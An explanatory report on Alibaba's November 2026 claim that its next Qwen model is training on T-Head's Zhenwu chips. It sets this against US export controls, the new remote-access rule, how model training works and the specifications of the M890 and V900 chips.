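# Alibaba's announcement that its next Qwen model is being trained on its own T-Head chips

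## What are Qwen and T-Head, and why did Alibaba's choice of chips matter in November 2026?

Alibaba is a Chinese technology group that began as an online marketplace and now also rents computing power and AI models to other companies through its large cloud business. Qwen (Qianwen in Chinese) is its family of AI models, and T-Head (Pingtouge) is the subsidiary that designs its chips. On 19 November 2026, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told analysts that the company had begun training its next Qwen model on T-Head chips. China's leading AI developers have relied mainly on hardware from the American company Nvidia. Three days before Wu's announcement, the United States had issued a rule to stop them from renting large amounts of that hardware abroad.

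Alibaba's cloud business is growing much faster than the rest of the company. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) put cloud revenue for July to September 2026 at nearly 61 billion yuan ($9 billion), up 53% from a year earlier, while the group's total revenue grew 10% to almost 272 billion yuan. Alibaba's capital spending rose 60% in the same quarter, to 50.5 billion yuan, as it built more AI infrastructure.

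Many Qwen models are free to download. Alibaba (2026) reported in March that developers had downloaded them more than a billion times from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, by 21 January 2026. Its Qwen consumer app had passed 300 million monthly users by February. Qwen4-Max, the flagship model when Wu made his announcement, came out that same week.

In that March statement, Alibaba also said that T-Head's processors had reached "scaled production" and could handle every stage of AI work, including training. The general claim was therefore eight months old by November, when Wu added that a particular model was already being trained on the chips. Ganglani (2026) noted in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* that Alibaba plans to list T-Head in Hong Kong. That plan gives the company a reason to speak well of the chips. Wu (Wu Yongming in Chinese) runs the group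 and also leads Alibaba Token Hub, a division that was new in March and brings the company's AI work under one management. Tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write.

### Why training needs thousands of chips at once

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and running it mostly means multiplying large tables of those numbers together. An ordinary processor does a few operations at a time, very quickly, while an AI chip has thousands of small arithmetic units that multiply at the same time, with fast memory next to them so that they don't have to wait for data. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, peaks at about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers.

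Training sets a model's parameters. The chips run the model on a batch of text, measure how badly it predicted each next token, work backwards to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, adjust every parameter slightly, and repeat with the next batch. Using the finished model to answer requests is called inference, and it doesn't change the parameters.

Pre-training repeats this over trillions of tokens and has traditionally used most of the computing power. Post-training refines the resulting model using example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted according to its score on each attempt. People in the industry call both stages "training", so a company that says it is training a model on a certain chip could mean the whole process or only post-training.

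A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic needed for pre-training at

6 × (parameters in use for each token) × (number of tokens).

The six comes from two operations per parameter to run the model forwards and about four to work back through the errors. A hypothetical model, not Qwen, that uses 200 billion parameters for each token and is trained on 50 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100 that sustains 40% of its peak would take some 4,750 years. Twenty thousand of them would take just under three months, provided they can work together while losing little efficiency.

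That condition is hard to meet because all the chips are adjusting the same set of parameters. Engineers usually give each group of chips its own copy of the model and its own share of the batch, and at the end of every step the groups have to pool their corrections before any of them can go on. One slow chip or bad cable can hold up thousands of other chips, and a failure can stop the run until someone restarts it from a saved copy. The links between chips and the software that recovers from faults therefore matter about as much as the speed of each chip.

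Inference has no such step, because one user's question doesn't depend on another's. Each group of chips only needs to be large enough to hold the model and run it at a reasonable speed. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up two terabytes, or the memory of at least 25 H100s. The links within a group still have to be fast, but an operator can serve more people by adding groups, which can be in different buildings and even use different makes of chip. A company can therefore have plenty of hardware that serves its customers well but none that can train its next large model.

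### From banned chips to rented ones

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, blocked sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to buyers in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes what followed as a steady expansion "in fits and starts". The bureau widened the restrictions in October 2023, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains.

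Nvidia kept selling in China by designing weaker chips that stayed within the limits, the best known being the H20. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, counted more than a million such chips shipped legally, including some from AMD and Intel. The US government later required a licence for the H20 too. It approved only limited quantities, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, a paper from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that argues for tight controls.

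Alibaba could not get around this by buying the chips through a foreign subsidiary. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going. The rule therefore covers an Alibaba data centre in Singapore as well as one in Hangzhou. The bureau restated the rule in guidance of 31 May 2026, which Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) summarises.

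In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security loosened the policy a little. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 is an improved H100, and the Institute for Progress rated it almost six times as powerful as the H20. The conditions were strict. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists proof that American buyers would not face shortages, third-party testing in the United States, and safeguards over who would use the chips, including remotely. Re-exports from other countries still faced a presumption of denial. On the same day, President Trump imposed a 25% duty on such chips made abroad that pass through the United States.

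Beijing, which wanted its technology companies to buy Chinese chips, was lukewarm about the offer. By 19 November, Nvidia had said it was "no longer shipping" chips including the H200, which Chan reads as a tougher stance on China. Nvidia made that decision itself, without a change in the law. In early December, the research firm Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) still treated a rollback of the H200 licences as something Washington might do.

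Renting was the larger gap in the export controls. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau issued an opinion in January 2009 that the export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200, could still rent thousands of them in Indonesia or Japan.

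Several Chinese companies have arranged to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips abroad. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Tan (2026) cites INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 of them in an Indonesian data centre. Tan thinks the cluster was large enough to fine-tune a frontier model but far too small to train a new one. In December 2025, the internet company Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for 15,000 B200s, which are Blackwell chips. That is more than six times as many as INF Tech used, so Tan's assessment of INF Tech's cluster does not apply to Tencent's.

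Tan writes that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, "seem to have primarily relied" on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models. This is an outsider's interpretation, not a disclosure by Alibaba. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, by Blablová and Rahman for the research group Epoch AI, similarly found that Alibaba and China's other top developers still depended mainly on Nvidia.

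Members of Congress had been trying to end the practice since 2024. A bill to bring remote access under export law passed the House of Representatives, stalled in the Senate, and then passed the House again in revised form.

### The November rule

The administration acted first. On 16 November 2026 the bureau filed an interim final rule, a type of rule that takes effect before the public has commented on it. It came into force on publication three days later, the day of Alibaba's earnings call. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council and gives the rule's purpose as keeping Chinese and other restricted users from getting round the chip controls through data centres in third countries.

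Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive only days before, over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reported that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, was suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. The scandal probably affected the timing of the remote access rule more than the decision to write it. *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, in The Information, had described the rule as long in the making and said it could help the department answer its critics.

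The central provision in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) regulates how the chips are used. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a "Country Group D:5" state. That group is the American list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. (The text uses "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order requires the term.) Officials will decide applications case by case, so the rule does not ban these exports outright.

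"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster and Wiley Rein. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is handling. An H100 has a TPP of just under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. A B200 has a TPP of roughly 36,000, so about 330 are enough. By this measure, INF Tech's cluster was about seven times the threshold and Tencent's order about 45 times.

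Training a model like the hypothetical one above on 760 H100s would take more than six years. The rule therefore applies well below the scale of frontier training and will also cover sizeable inference services. Splitting a job between sites doesn't avoid the limit, which applies to linked data centres as if they were one.

The provision also covers chips already in place. An operator that starts supplying Chinese customers above the limit needs a licence even if the chips arrived years ago for some other purpose. One that was already doing so before publication has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Tan had noted in May that Chinese customers were reserving capacity in Southeast Asia on contracts of five to seven years, so much existing business is at risk. Tan had also called such rentals perfectly legal, but the new rule contains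 assertions about the legal status of past arrangements that Morrison Foerster call "significant but contestable".

Commercial recommender systems, which pick products for shoppers or posts for readers, are exempt. This exemption helps Alibaba's shopping sites but not Qwen.

A separate provision covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in these countries, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files the required reports. The first four countries are in Southeast Asia, where Alibaba seems to have trained its best models. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories, and it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a never-enforced worldwide licensing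 scheme from the last days of the Biden administration.

Chinese companies may still be able to rent computing inside the United States, because the provision on remote access deals with overseas data centres. Tan had pointed out this option, which exists because selling chips to a data centre in the United States is not an export. Tan warned that closing off only overseas data centres would push Chinese companies towards American ones. In Tan's view, they have probably avoided those because American agencies can more easily watch what happens on American soil.

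### How much computing is at stake

In October, a month before the rule, the Institute for Progress published an estimate that remote access through overseas data centres could supply roughly a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. The Russian trade site ServerNews relayed the underlying numbers from the South China Morning Post in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The numbers are in H100 equivalents and include legal imports, smuggled chips and Chinese-made ones.

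| | 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access abroad | 1.0 million | 2.8 million |
| All AI computing available to China | 4.6 million | 8.8 million |
| Share from remote access | 22% | 32% |

If the rule worked perfectly and nothing replaced the lost capacity, China would end 2027 with about 6 million H100 equivalents, still more than it has now. On these figures, the rule would slow the growth of Chinese computing but not shrink it. But computing capacity is not all interchangeable, and a single total doesn't show the differences. If Tan is right about where the leading companies trained their models, the rented share includes the large, modern clusters that those companies would miss most. The estimate is also a forecast from an organisation that was campaigning for such a rule, and it covers China as a whole, not Alibaba specifically.

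Rhodium Group modelled strict enforcement on remote access and smuggling, combined with an end to H200 licences. It found that American computing power would rise from six times China's to twelve times in 2027. After that, the lead would depend mostly on how many chips China can make for itself. By 2030 it would be seventeen times if Chinese production grows slowly and five times if it grows fast.

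The Chinese government called the new rule "economic coercion". Tencent, which reported its results on 18 November, expected no harm to its cloud business because that business mainly runs inference, which its strategy chief, James Mitchell, said needs only a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. But Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said training the next version of its Hunyuan model would now take longer, and that the rule "sets everyone back in China".

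Alibaba reported its results a day later. It warned analysts that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad and said it was still assessing the consequences. Wu announced the training run on T-Head's chips to the same analysts.

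## What exactly did Eddie Wu say on the earnings call?

Wu spoke about training on T-Head chips twice during the call, first in his prepared remarks and again while answering analysts. Both times he said that work on the next Qwen model had already begun, according to both the Chinese and English accounts. The accounts differ on whether T-Head's current chips can already train the very largest models or whether that ability will come with a new generation of chips in early 2027.

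### The prepared remarks

The live video listing on the Chinese financial portal Eastmoney, *【视频直播】阿里巴巴2026年9月份季度业绩电话会* (2026), suggests that the call began at about 20:00 Beijing time. By 20:12 the business news service Yicai had published the sentence that made the headlines, in *吴泳铭：千问已在平头哥上训练下一代模型* (2026). The fullest record of Wu's opening statement is a Chinese transcript, CFi.CN's *阿里巴巴电话会：正使用自研芯片训练下一代新模型，AI产品年化收入已超过100亿美元* (2026), which the site reposted from the financial news service Wallstreetcn at 20:32. It stops where Wu hands over to his finance chief, so it has none of the questions.

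Wu began by saying that demand for computing power would outrun supply worldwide for years. He then took four subjects in turn: the cloud business, T-Head's chips, models and applications, and shopping. Under chips he gave the roadmap for T-Head's Zhenwu line, with the M890 this year, the V900 in 2027 and the J900 in 2028. He linked the largest models to the V900. Supernodes made of V900 chips, he said, would be able to handle both training and inference for "ultra-large-scale" models. (A supernode is a group of AI chips joined by very fast links so that they work almost as one machine.)

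After more remarks about the future, Wu said that Qwen was already training its next-generation model on T-Head's chips, and that Model Studio, the service through which Alibaba Cloud's customers use AI models, was already running inference on domestic chips. He said that developing chips and models together would keep lowering the cost of computing. He mentioned Qwen4-Max only later, in the section on models, as a new release with 2.4 trillion "backbone" parameters.

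Wu named T-Head when he spoke about training, but for inference he used the wider term "domestic chips", which also includes chips from Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese designers. TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026) interpreted the two statements together as extending T-Head's role to both training and inference. T-Head chips may well do much of Model Studio's inference, since Alibaba had said in March that they could handle every stage of AI work, but Wu didn't say this in his sentence about Model Studio.

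The transcript contains errors. It has the wrong first character in "Zhenwu", uses the English name "Model Studio" where a Chinese speaker would say Bailian, and gives the whole group's much slower growth rate as the cloud division's. Someone at Wallstreetcn probably translated it hurriedly back into Chinese from an English feed. The sentence about Qwen is still reliable, because Yicai had already published nearly the same words in Chinese with the correct product names.

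Wu also made a written statement on the results, which *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (Cheng, 2026) quotes at some length. In it he mentions the new V900 but not which chips Qwen trains on, so the news came from his spoken remarks.

Wu's sentence drew so much attention because it broke with normal practice. Chinese model companies have usually trained on foreign chips and kept domestic ones for inference, as Wang (2026) explains in *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI*. The practice is common enough to have a four-character nickname, roughly "train outside, infer inside". Wang calls Wu's sentence a landmark, but says only that T-Head's chips have started to be used for training.

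### Two versions of one answer

Wu made his stronger claim in the question period. At 23:23 Eastmoney reposted *阿里CEO吴泳铭：未来绝大部分模型会完全依赖于国产芯片做训练* (2026), a report by the Chinese business newspaper 21st Century Business Herald. According to the report, Wu said that T-Head's new generation of chips would be fully able to support training ultra-large-scale models in the first quarter of 2027. It then quotes him directly as saying that Alibaba had "in fact" already started training its next-generation model on "this year's generation" of T-Head chips. He then predicted that most future models from Alibaba, its partners or its customers would depend entirely on domestic chips for training.

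Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026), dated the same day, reported that Alibaba was already using its own chips to train the next Qwen and expected them to fully support ultra-large-scale training by the first quarter of 2027.

Ganglani reported in Fortune that Wu also said the company's current T-Head chips were "already capable of fully supporting" training runs for large models, including ultra-large-scale ones.

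| Account | Which chips | When they can train ultra-large-scale models | In quotation marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21st Century Business Herald | T-Head's new generation | First quarter of 2027 | Neither the chips nor the date |
| Yicai Global | Alibaba's own chips, no generation given | By the first quarter of 2027 | Neither the chips nor the date |
| Ganglani | T-Head's current chips | Already | "Already", but not "current" |

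No account quotes Wu's whole claim. Ganglani's direct quotation begins after the subject of the sentence, so the word "current" is Ganglani's own and could be a misunderstanding of which chips Wu meant. The Chinese newspaper paraphrases the sentence that gives the date and starts quoting Wu at the next one.

Both versions could be true, since the new chips' ability to do the job doesn't rule out the current ones. But if the current chips were already good enough for the largest models, Wu would have little reason to give a date for their successors.

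The dated version is probably closer to what Wu said. In his prepared remarks, about an hour earlier, he had connected ultra-large-scale training with the V900, and he expects mass production of that chip to begin in the first quarter of 2027. The Chinese sentences also follow logically in this version: the new chips will be ready for the biggest models early next year, and in fact Alibaba has already started on this year's. An interpreter working at speed could easily have moved "already" from the second sentence into the first. That is a guess, though, and "already capable" is a definite phrase to produce by accident.

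In the Chinese report, "fully" modifies "can" (完全可以), a common way of saying that something is certainly possible. It needn't mean that the chips will support every part of the work, or that today's chips support it only partly.

If T-Head's present chips can train the largest models, Alibaba could already be training a successor to Qwen4-Max entirely on its own hardware. The November rule would then reduce its capacity, but it could still build a flagship model. If only the V900 will be able to do that, the training Wu described is probably more limited. It might be for a smaller model, or post-training, or the first part of a run that Alibaba means to move to the new chips later. Alibaba would also need Nvidia hardware for its biggest runs until the V900 arrived in quantity. The rule's grace period for existing rentals abroad ends in the middle of the same quarter.

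Even the dated version is open to interpretation, because Wu gave no threshold for "ultra-large-scale". Qwen4-Max, at 2.4 trillion parameters, seems to qualify, but he didn't say so.

The original recording should settle the wording. According to the transcript *BABA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, Alibaba's head of investor relations, Lydia Lu, said on the call for the quarter to June 2025 that the company was webcasting it and would post a replay on its website the same day. If Alibaba did the same this time, anyone who understands Chinese can check which chips Wu was talking about and whether he gave a date. The company does not seem to have published a transcript, and the press accounts have only fragments of the answer, so published sources do not resolve the conflict. A recording would establish only what Wu claimed about the chips, not how well they perform.

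### The cautions

Wu was much less confident about the coming year than the headlines about Qwen suggested. He said that the new export rules would affect next year's products and services and that the supply chain was uncertain. He immediately added that Alibaba's progress with domestic computing power was ahead of its original expectations. Caixin's *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期 即时零售明显减亏* (2026) quotes both points, and Ganglani reports much the same in English.

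Ganglani reported that Wu told analysts it was "too early at this stage" to know how the restrictions would affect Qwen's development. Wu expected T-Head's output to rise in 2027 or 2028 and said Alibaba would then have more control over how fast it releases new foundation models. Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026) shortened this to "more controllable". Wu's remark implies that Alibaba doesn't fully control the pace now. It also seems inconsistent with the claim that today's chips can already train models of any size, unless Alibaba has too few of them.

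Wu said chips were scarce. He predicted that 2027 and 2028 would be the tightest years for computing power in China, according to a National Business Daily report, *阿里巴巴吴泳铭：2027、2028年将是中国算力最紧缺的两年 平头哥会成为阿里云芯片主力* (2026). T-Head's best chips would therefore go first to training large models, starting with Alibaba's own and then those of its closest partners. He expected T-Head to supply most of the company's new AI chips from 2027 onwards.

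The shortage affected the forecast for the cloud business. Wu expected its revenue to grow by 30% to 45% in the next financial year, which TMTPost's *阿里被迫“收手”* (2026) specifies as April 2027 to March 2028. TMTPost describes this as a cut, and Wang puts the earlier figure at 50%. Under the new forecast, every 100 yuan of revenue would become 130 to 145 yuan a year later instead of 150, which is 3% to 13% less.

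Wu expected growth to return to 50% or more in 2028 as domestic chips became plentiful. Yicai Global reported that the target "remains" 30% to 45% and put the recovery in the second half of 2028. In Phoenix's Chinese-language report, *阿里CEO：AI算力依然供不应求，预计在2028年有所好转* (2026), Wu says that fast growth will resume in 2028 and that cash flow will turn positive in the second half of that year. Yicai Global probably conflated the two dates. Its word "remains", which implies that the target had not changed, is also hard to reconcile with the other reports and with investors' reaction. According to Wang, Alibaba's American shares rose more than 3% on the results before the market opened, but closed down 1.26% after the call.

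In September, at Alibaba's annual cloud conference, Wu said that its data centres would exceed 20 gigawatts worldwide by 2032. On the call he said that this target might have to come down too, and that the rule would also affect capital spending, Caixin reported.

But Wu did not change the 2030 goal of $100 billion in cloud revenue from outside customers at a margin above 20%. Rough arithmetic suggests that meeting it depends heavily on the recovery he forecast. In the prepared remarks he said that AI products brought in 17.9 billion yuan in the quarter, or 49% of recurring revenue from outside customers. The total was therefore about 36.5 billion yuan, or roughly $22 billion a year. Reaching $100 billion in 2030 would take growth of just under 50% a year. If revenue grows only 30% in the first year, growth would have to average about 55% in the remaining years.

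Wu said Alibaba might need more foreign partners for the AI part of its overseas cloud business, and that in the long run it could even export its own chips, once it had met demand at home. The Chinese financial news agency Cailian Press reported these remarks at 21:07, soon after he made them, in *阿里CEO吴泳铭：正在评估算力出口规则对海外云业务的影响* (2026).

### What Wu left out

None of these accounts includes Wu's name or size for the model in training. The only description is "next-generation," which could refer to a flagship or to any of the many small models in the Qwen family. Wu didn't say "flagship," though most listeners assumed he meant one and may be right.

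He also didn't say how many chips Alibaba is using, a large omission because the number would give a good idea of the model's size. He didn't say when the training started or when it would finish.

He also did not say how much of the training is being done on T-Head's chips. His statement would be true if they did a tenth of the computing or all of it. In the answer that 21st Century Business Herald quotes, he said that most models will rely "entirely" on domestic chips in the future, but he did not apply that word to the model now in training.

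Wu also did not specify the stage of training. He said only that Alibaba had begun "training" the present model, but his forecast explicitly covered both pre-training and post-training, so he plainly had the distinction in mind. Pre-training at full scale would be the more impressive achievement, and Alibaba would have an obvious reason to announce it, particularly with T-Head's stock market listing ahead. Still, AI companies often keep such details from their competitors, so his silence is only weak evidence that the work is post-training.

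Alibaba had released Qwen4-Max that week and Wu described it on the call as new, so it is fairly clear that the "next-generation" model is a later one. He did not say which chips had trained Qwen4-Max.

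## Which T-Head chips are training the model?

The chip is very probably the Zhenwu M890, which T-Head launched in May 2026. Wu told analysts that training had begun on "this year's generation" of T-Head chips, and the M890 is the only 2026 chip in the roadmap he set out earlier in the call, as Yicai reported it. But no published account reports that he named a chip when he said training had begun, so the identification is inferred from two remarks about an hour apart.

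Wu's comments on the previous earnings call, on 20 August, support it. According to Lanjing Finance's *阿里吴咏铭：平头哥芯片训练推理多样性国产第一* (2026), he said T-Head's first "fully domestic" generation, which can only mean the M890, had just gone on sale as supernodes on Alibaba Cloud. A second domestic generation, which must be the V900, would begin tape-out (when a designer sends the finished design to the factory) in the second half of 2026. Wu said it would have the computing power and the links to take over large-scale model training.

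So three months before his disputed answer about ultra-large-scale models, Wu was already connecting that kind of work with the V900. TechNode's *Alibaba expects second-generation T-Head chip to tape out and enter production* (2026) makes the same claim in English. This makes it more likely that his date of early 2027 also referred to the V900, and that Ganglani's version, in which the current chips can already do everything, came from a mix-up. The chips are easy to confuse because the press has used the same label for both. Yicai reported in August that Wu had described the M890 as the "new-generation" T-Head chip, and 21st Century Business Herald was using that phrase by November for the chip due in 2027.

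### Could other chips be doing part of the work?

Wu's sentence does not rule out other hardware alongside the M890, and older Zhenwu chips are the most plausible candidates. T-Head had shipped more than half a million of them before the M890 supernodes went on sale. Wu said in August that customers, including self-driving companies and developers of large models, were using T-Head chips for training as well as inference.

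Alibaba Cloud can also combine different types of chips in one cluster, up to a limit of 130,000 chips according to ITBear科技资讯's *国产大模型迎里程碑突破！灵骏真武M890超节点正式上线* (2026). In pre-training, however, the older chips would delay the faster M890s at every step. Engineers can give the slower chips a smaller share of each batch, but that adds complications.

Reinforcement learning suits a mixed cluster better. The model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which is inference. Older chips could do that while M890s update the parameters, and Nvidia chips could do either job.

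The V900 can be playing only a small part in the training, if any. In late September T-Head already had samples in internal testing, Lu Shenghua, who works on the company's software ecosystem, told the semiconductor news site JiWei (*平头哥不装了*, 2026). Engineers often test a new chip with real workloads, so a little of Qwen's training may well have run on a V900. But first samples usually number in the dozens or hundreds, and a big training run needs thousands of chips in working servers. Lu said it normally takes about a year to get from a fully tested chip to servers in racks, though Alibaba was trying to go faster.

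If Alibaba is training the model on the M890, the training probably hasn't been going on for long. Alibaba had some of the chips by May, when it reported an internal test in which a Qwen model spent 35 hours writing low-level code for one. The first M890 supernodes went on sale to cloud customers only in August, at a data centre in Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, and Wu said shipments had climbed since. A large run could have started before the summer only if Alibaba kept much of the early production for itself.

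### The M890 and its predecessor

Alibaba (2026) announced the M890 on 20 May, with 144 gigabytes of memory and links that exchange data with other chips at 800 gigabytes a second. Digital Citizen's *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu M890 AI chip with 144GB HBM3* identifies the memory as HBM3, a fast type built in stacked layers. The preceding chip, the Zhenwu 810E, which Digital Citizen dates to the second quarter of 2024, has 96 gigabytes of memory and links that run at 700 gigabytes a second.

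Wu said in August that T-Head's chips have a GPU architecture, which he called unusual among Chinese AI chips. GPUs can be programmed for a wide range of operations, whereas some AI chips devote more of their circuitry to a few fixed ones. This flexibility helps with training because researchers keep changing their methods. Wu exaggerated how unusual the architecture is, since two other Chinese companies, Moore Threads and MetaX, also design GPUs.

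The M890's circuits can calculate directly in number formats from FP32 down to FP4. FP32 uses 32 bits for each value, which allows about four billion bit patterns, while FP4 uses 4 bits, which allows sixteen. Storing a model's parameters in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the memory they need by three-quarters, and chips can usually do more operations per second on values with fewer bits.

Inference can use very low-precision numbers, but training needs more precision because it adds up a huge number of tiny adjustments, many of which a coarse format would round to zero. Engineers therefore keep a precise copy of the parameters even when they do much of the multiplication in 8 bits or fewer. A chip that supports the whole range of formats can do both, which is why Alibaba markets the M890 for training and inference.

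Alibaba's launch statement says the M890 has three times the performance of the 810E, but doesn't specify the number format or the task, or give the chip's arithmetic speed in operations a second. (Wccftech's headline says three times the performance of Nvidia's H20, a comparison that Alibaba's statement doesn't make.) ITBear科技资讯 reports that the improvement over the 810E is up to three times in training for uses such as self-driving cars and robots, but at most one and a half times in inference for AI agents. Three times therefore seems to be the best result on certain training jobs, and Alibaba's engineers may get less when training Qwen.

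### How the M890s work together

M890 accelerators exchange data through another T-Head chip, the ICN Switch 1.0, which does no AI arithmetic itself. The switch carries up to 25.6 terabits a second in total, and Alibaba says it lets 64 accelerators communicate without congestion. Digital Citizen reports a delay of under 150 nanoseconds between any two of them.

One switch can't connect 64 M890s at full speed. Its 25.6 terabits a second, shared equally, gives each chip 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second, a sixteenth of the 800 gigabytes a second that Alibaba gives for an M890's links. Running all 64 at full speed would need sixteen switches, each connected to every chip, or eight if Alibaba's figure counts traffic in both directions.

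Qwen's biggest models and many of their rivals need this speed because they use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many blocks of parameters, the "experts". The experts are spread over many chips. At each mixture-of-experts layer, every token has to go to the chips that hold its experts and the results have to come back, so nearly every chip is sending data to nearly every other chip. On slow links, the chips would spend much of their time waiting for data.

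Alibaba built the Panjiu AL128 around these parts. It is a single rack with 128 accelerators, T-Head's Yitian processors to manage them, and T-Head's Panmai cards to connect the rack to others. Alibaba didn't explain in its statement how a switch for 64 accelerators serves a rack of 128. The rack may contain two separate groups of 64, or a second layer of switches may connect the groups. Separate groups would match the supernodes of 64 M890s that Alibaba Cloud began selling in August.

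Alibaba also claims that the AL128 has internal bandwidth on the order of a petabyte a second. The links of its 128 M890s add up to only about a tenth of that, so the company must also be counting something else, perhaps the traffic between each chip and its own memory.

The 64 chips in one cloud supernode have 9.2 terabytes of memory in total. Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba's flagship in August, has 2.4 trillion parameters, which take up 4.8 terabytes at two bytes each. It therefore fits in one supernode and leaves almost half the memory for conversations in progress. ITBear科技资讯 says a supernode can run a model of ten trillion parameters. At one byte each, those parameters would take up 10 terabytes, which is more than the supernode has, so the claim depends on FP4 or a format of similar size.

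In May, Alibaba promoted the AL128 mainly for inference, describing it as a machine for the sudden bursts of requests that AI agents produce. The best-known evidence of what M890 supernodes can do is also about inference. 赵 (2026), in *平头哥发布新一代AI芯片真武V900，明春上市*, reported that they had successfully run Qwen3.8 and Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, both with more than two trillion parameters. JiWei concluded that the chips had proved themselves in real training as well as inference. But ITBear科技资讯 had earlier reported, more specifically, that the two models were answering users' requests on M890 supernodes, which doesn't show that M890s trained either of them.

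To train a large model, Alibaba has to connect many supernodes through an ordinary data-centre network, which is slower than the links inside each supernode. Engineers usually keep the constant exchanges between the model's experts inside a supernode where they can, and use the slower network mainly to combine the corrections at the end of each training step. A bigger supernode can keep more of the traffic on the fast links.

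### The V900 and the J900

T-Head's next chip, the V900, has a much larger supernode. Wu unveiled the chip on 22 September 2026 at Apsara, Alibaba's annual cloud conference, and called it the most powerful AI chip in China.

| | 810E | M890 | V900 | J900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Second quarter of 2024 | Launched May 2026 | Mass production in first quarter of 2027 | 2028 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 144 GB | 216 GB | Not announced |
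| Links between chips | 700 GB/s | 800 GB/s | 1,200 GB/s | Not announced |
| Alibaba's performance claim | – | 3 × 810E | 3 × M890 | "Continuous performance leap" |
| Supernode | – | 64 chips (cloud) or 128 (AL128 rack) | About 1,000 chips | Not announced |

If the two claims are taken at face value, a V900 is nine times as fast as an 810E. Its links are only 1.7 times as fast. Relative to its computing speed, an M890 has less than 40% of the 810E's link speed, and a V900 has half as much as an M890. Later chips therefore have to do more work for every byte they exchange, or they will spend more of their time waiting for data. The imbalance may be smaller if Alibaba's claimed speedups apply only to the fastest number formats.

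Outsiders can't check those multiples for the V900 either. The day after the launch, Downing (2026) noted in *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator* that even a theoretical arithmetic speed "remains elusive". Without that figure, outsiders also can't verify Wu's claim that the chip is China's most powerful. Lu, of T-Head, was fairly dismissive of such speed ratings. He compared them to a character's combat score in a video game and told JiWei that customers care about how much faster their whole application runs for the money.

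*Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China's most powerful AI chip* (2026) summarises some details T-Head published about the V900's number formats. T-Head redesigned the units that multiply tables of numbers so that 8-bit and 4-bit calculations are more precise, and it added options for MXFP8 and MXFP4. In these formats, a block of neighbouring values, typically 32, shares one scaling factor. Four bits can distinguish very few sizes, but the shared factor adjusts their range to fit the values in the block, so less information is lost. Smaller blocks fit the data more closely but need more scaling factors. T-Head lets engineers choose the block size, which could make low-precision training more practical.

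More than a thousand V900s will be able to exchange data at full bandwidth in one supernode, according to Zhao. They will also share a single set of memory addresses, so one chip can read another's memory directly, without the other having to package and send the data. A thousand V900s have 216 terabytes of memory, about 23 times as much as a 64-chip M890 supernode. This probably explains why Wu associated ultra-large-scale training with the V900's supernodes and not just with the faster chip.

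Wu also said that a single cluster could contain up to 500,000 V900s. Such a cluster would consist of hundreds of supernodes connected by a new data-centre network that Alibaba Cloud has designed. Alibaba has not announced a cluster of that size, which would need nearly as many chips as the roughly 560,000 Zhenwu chips of all kinds that T-Head had shipped by May 2026.

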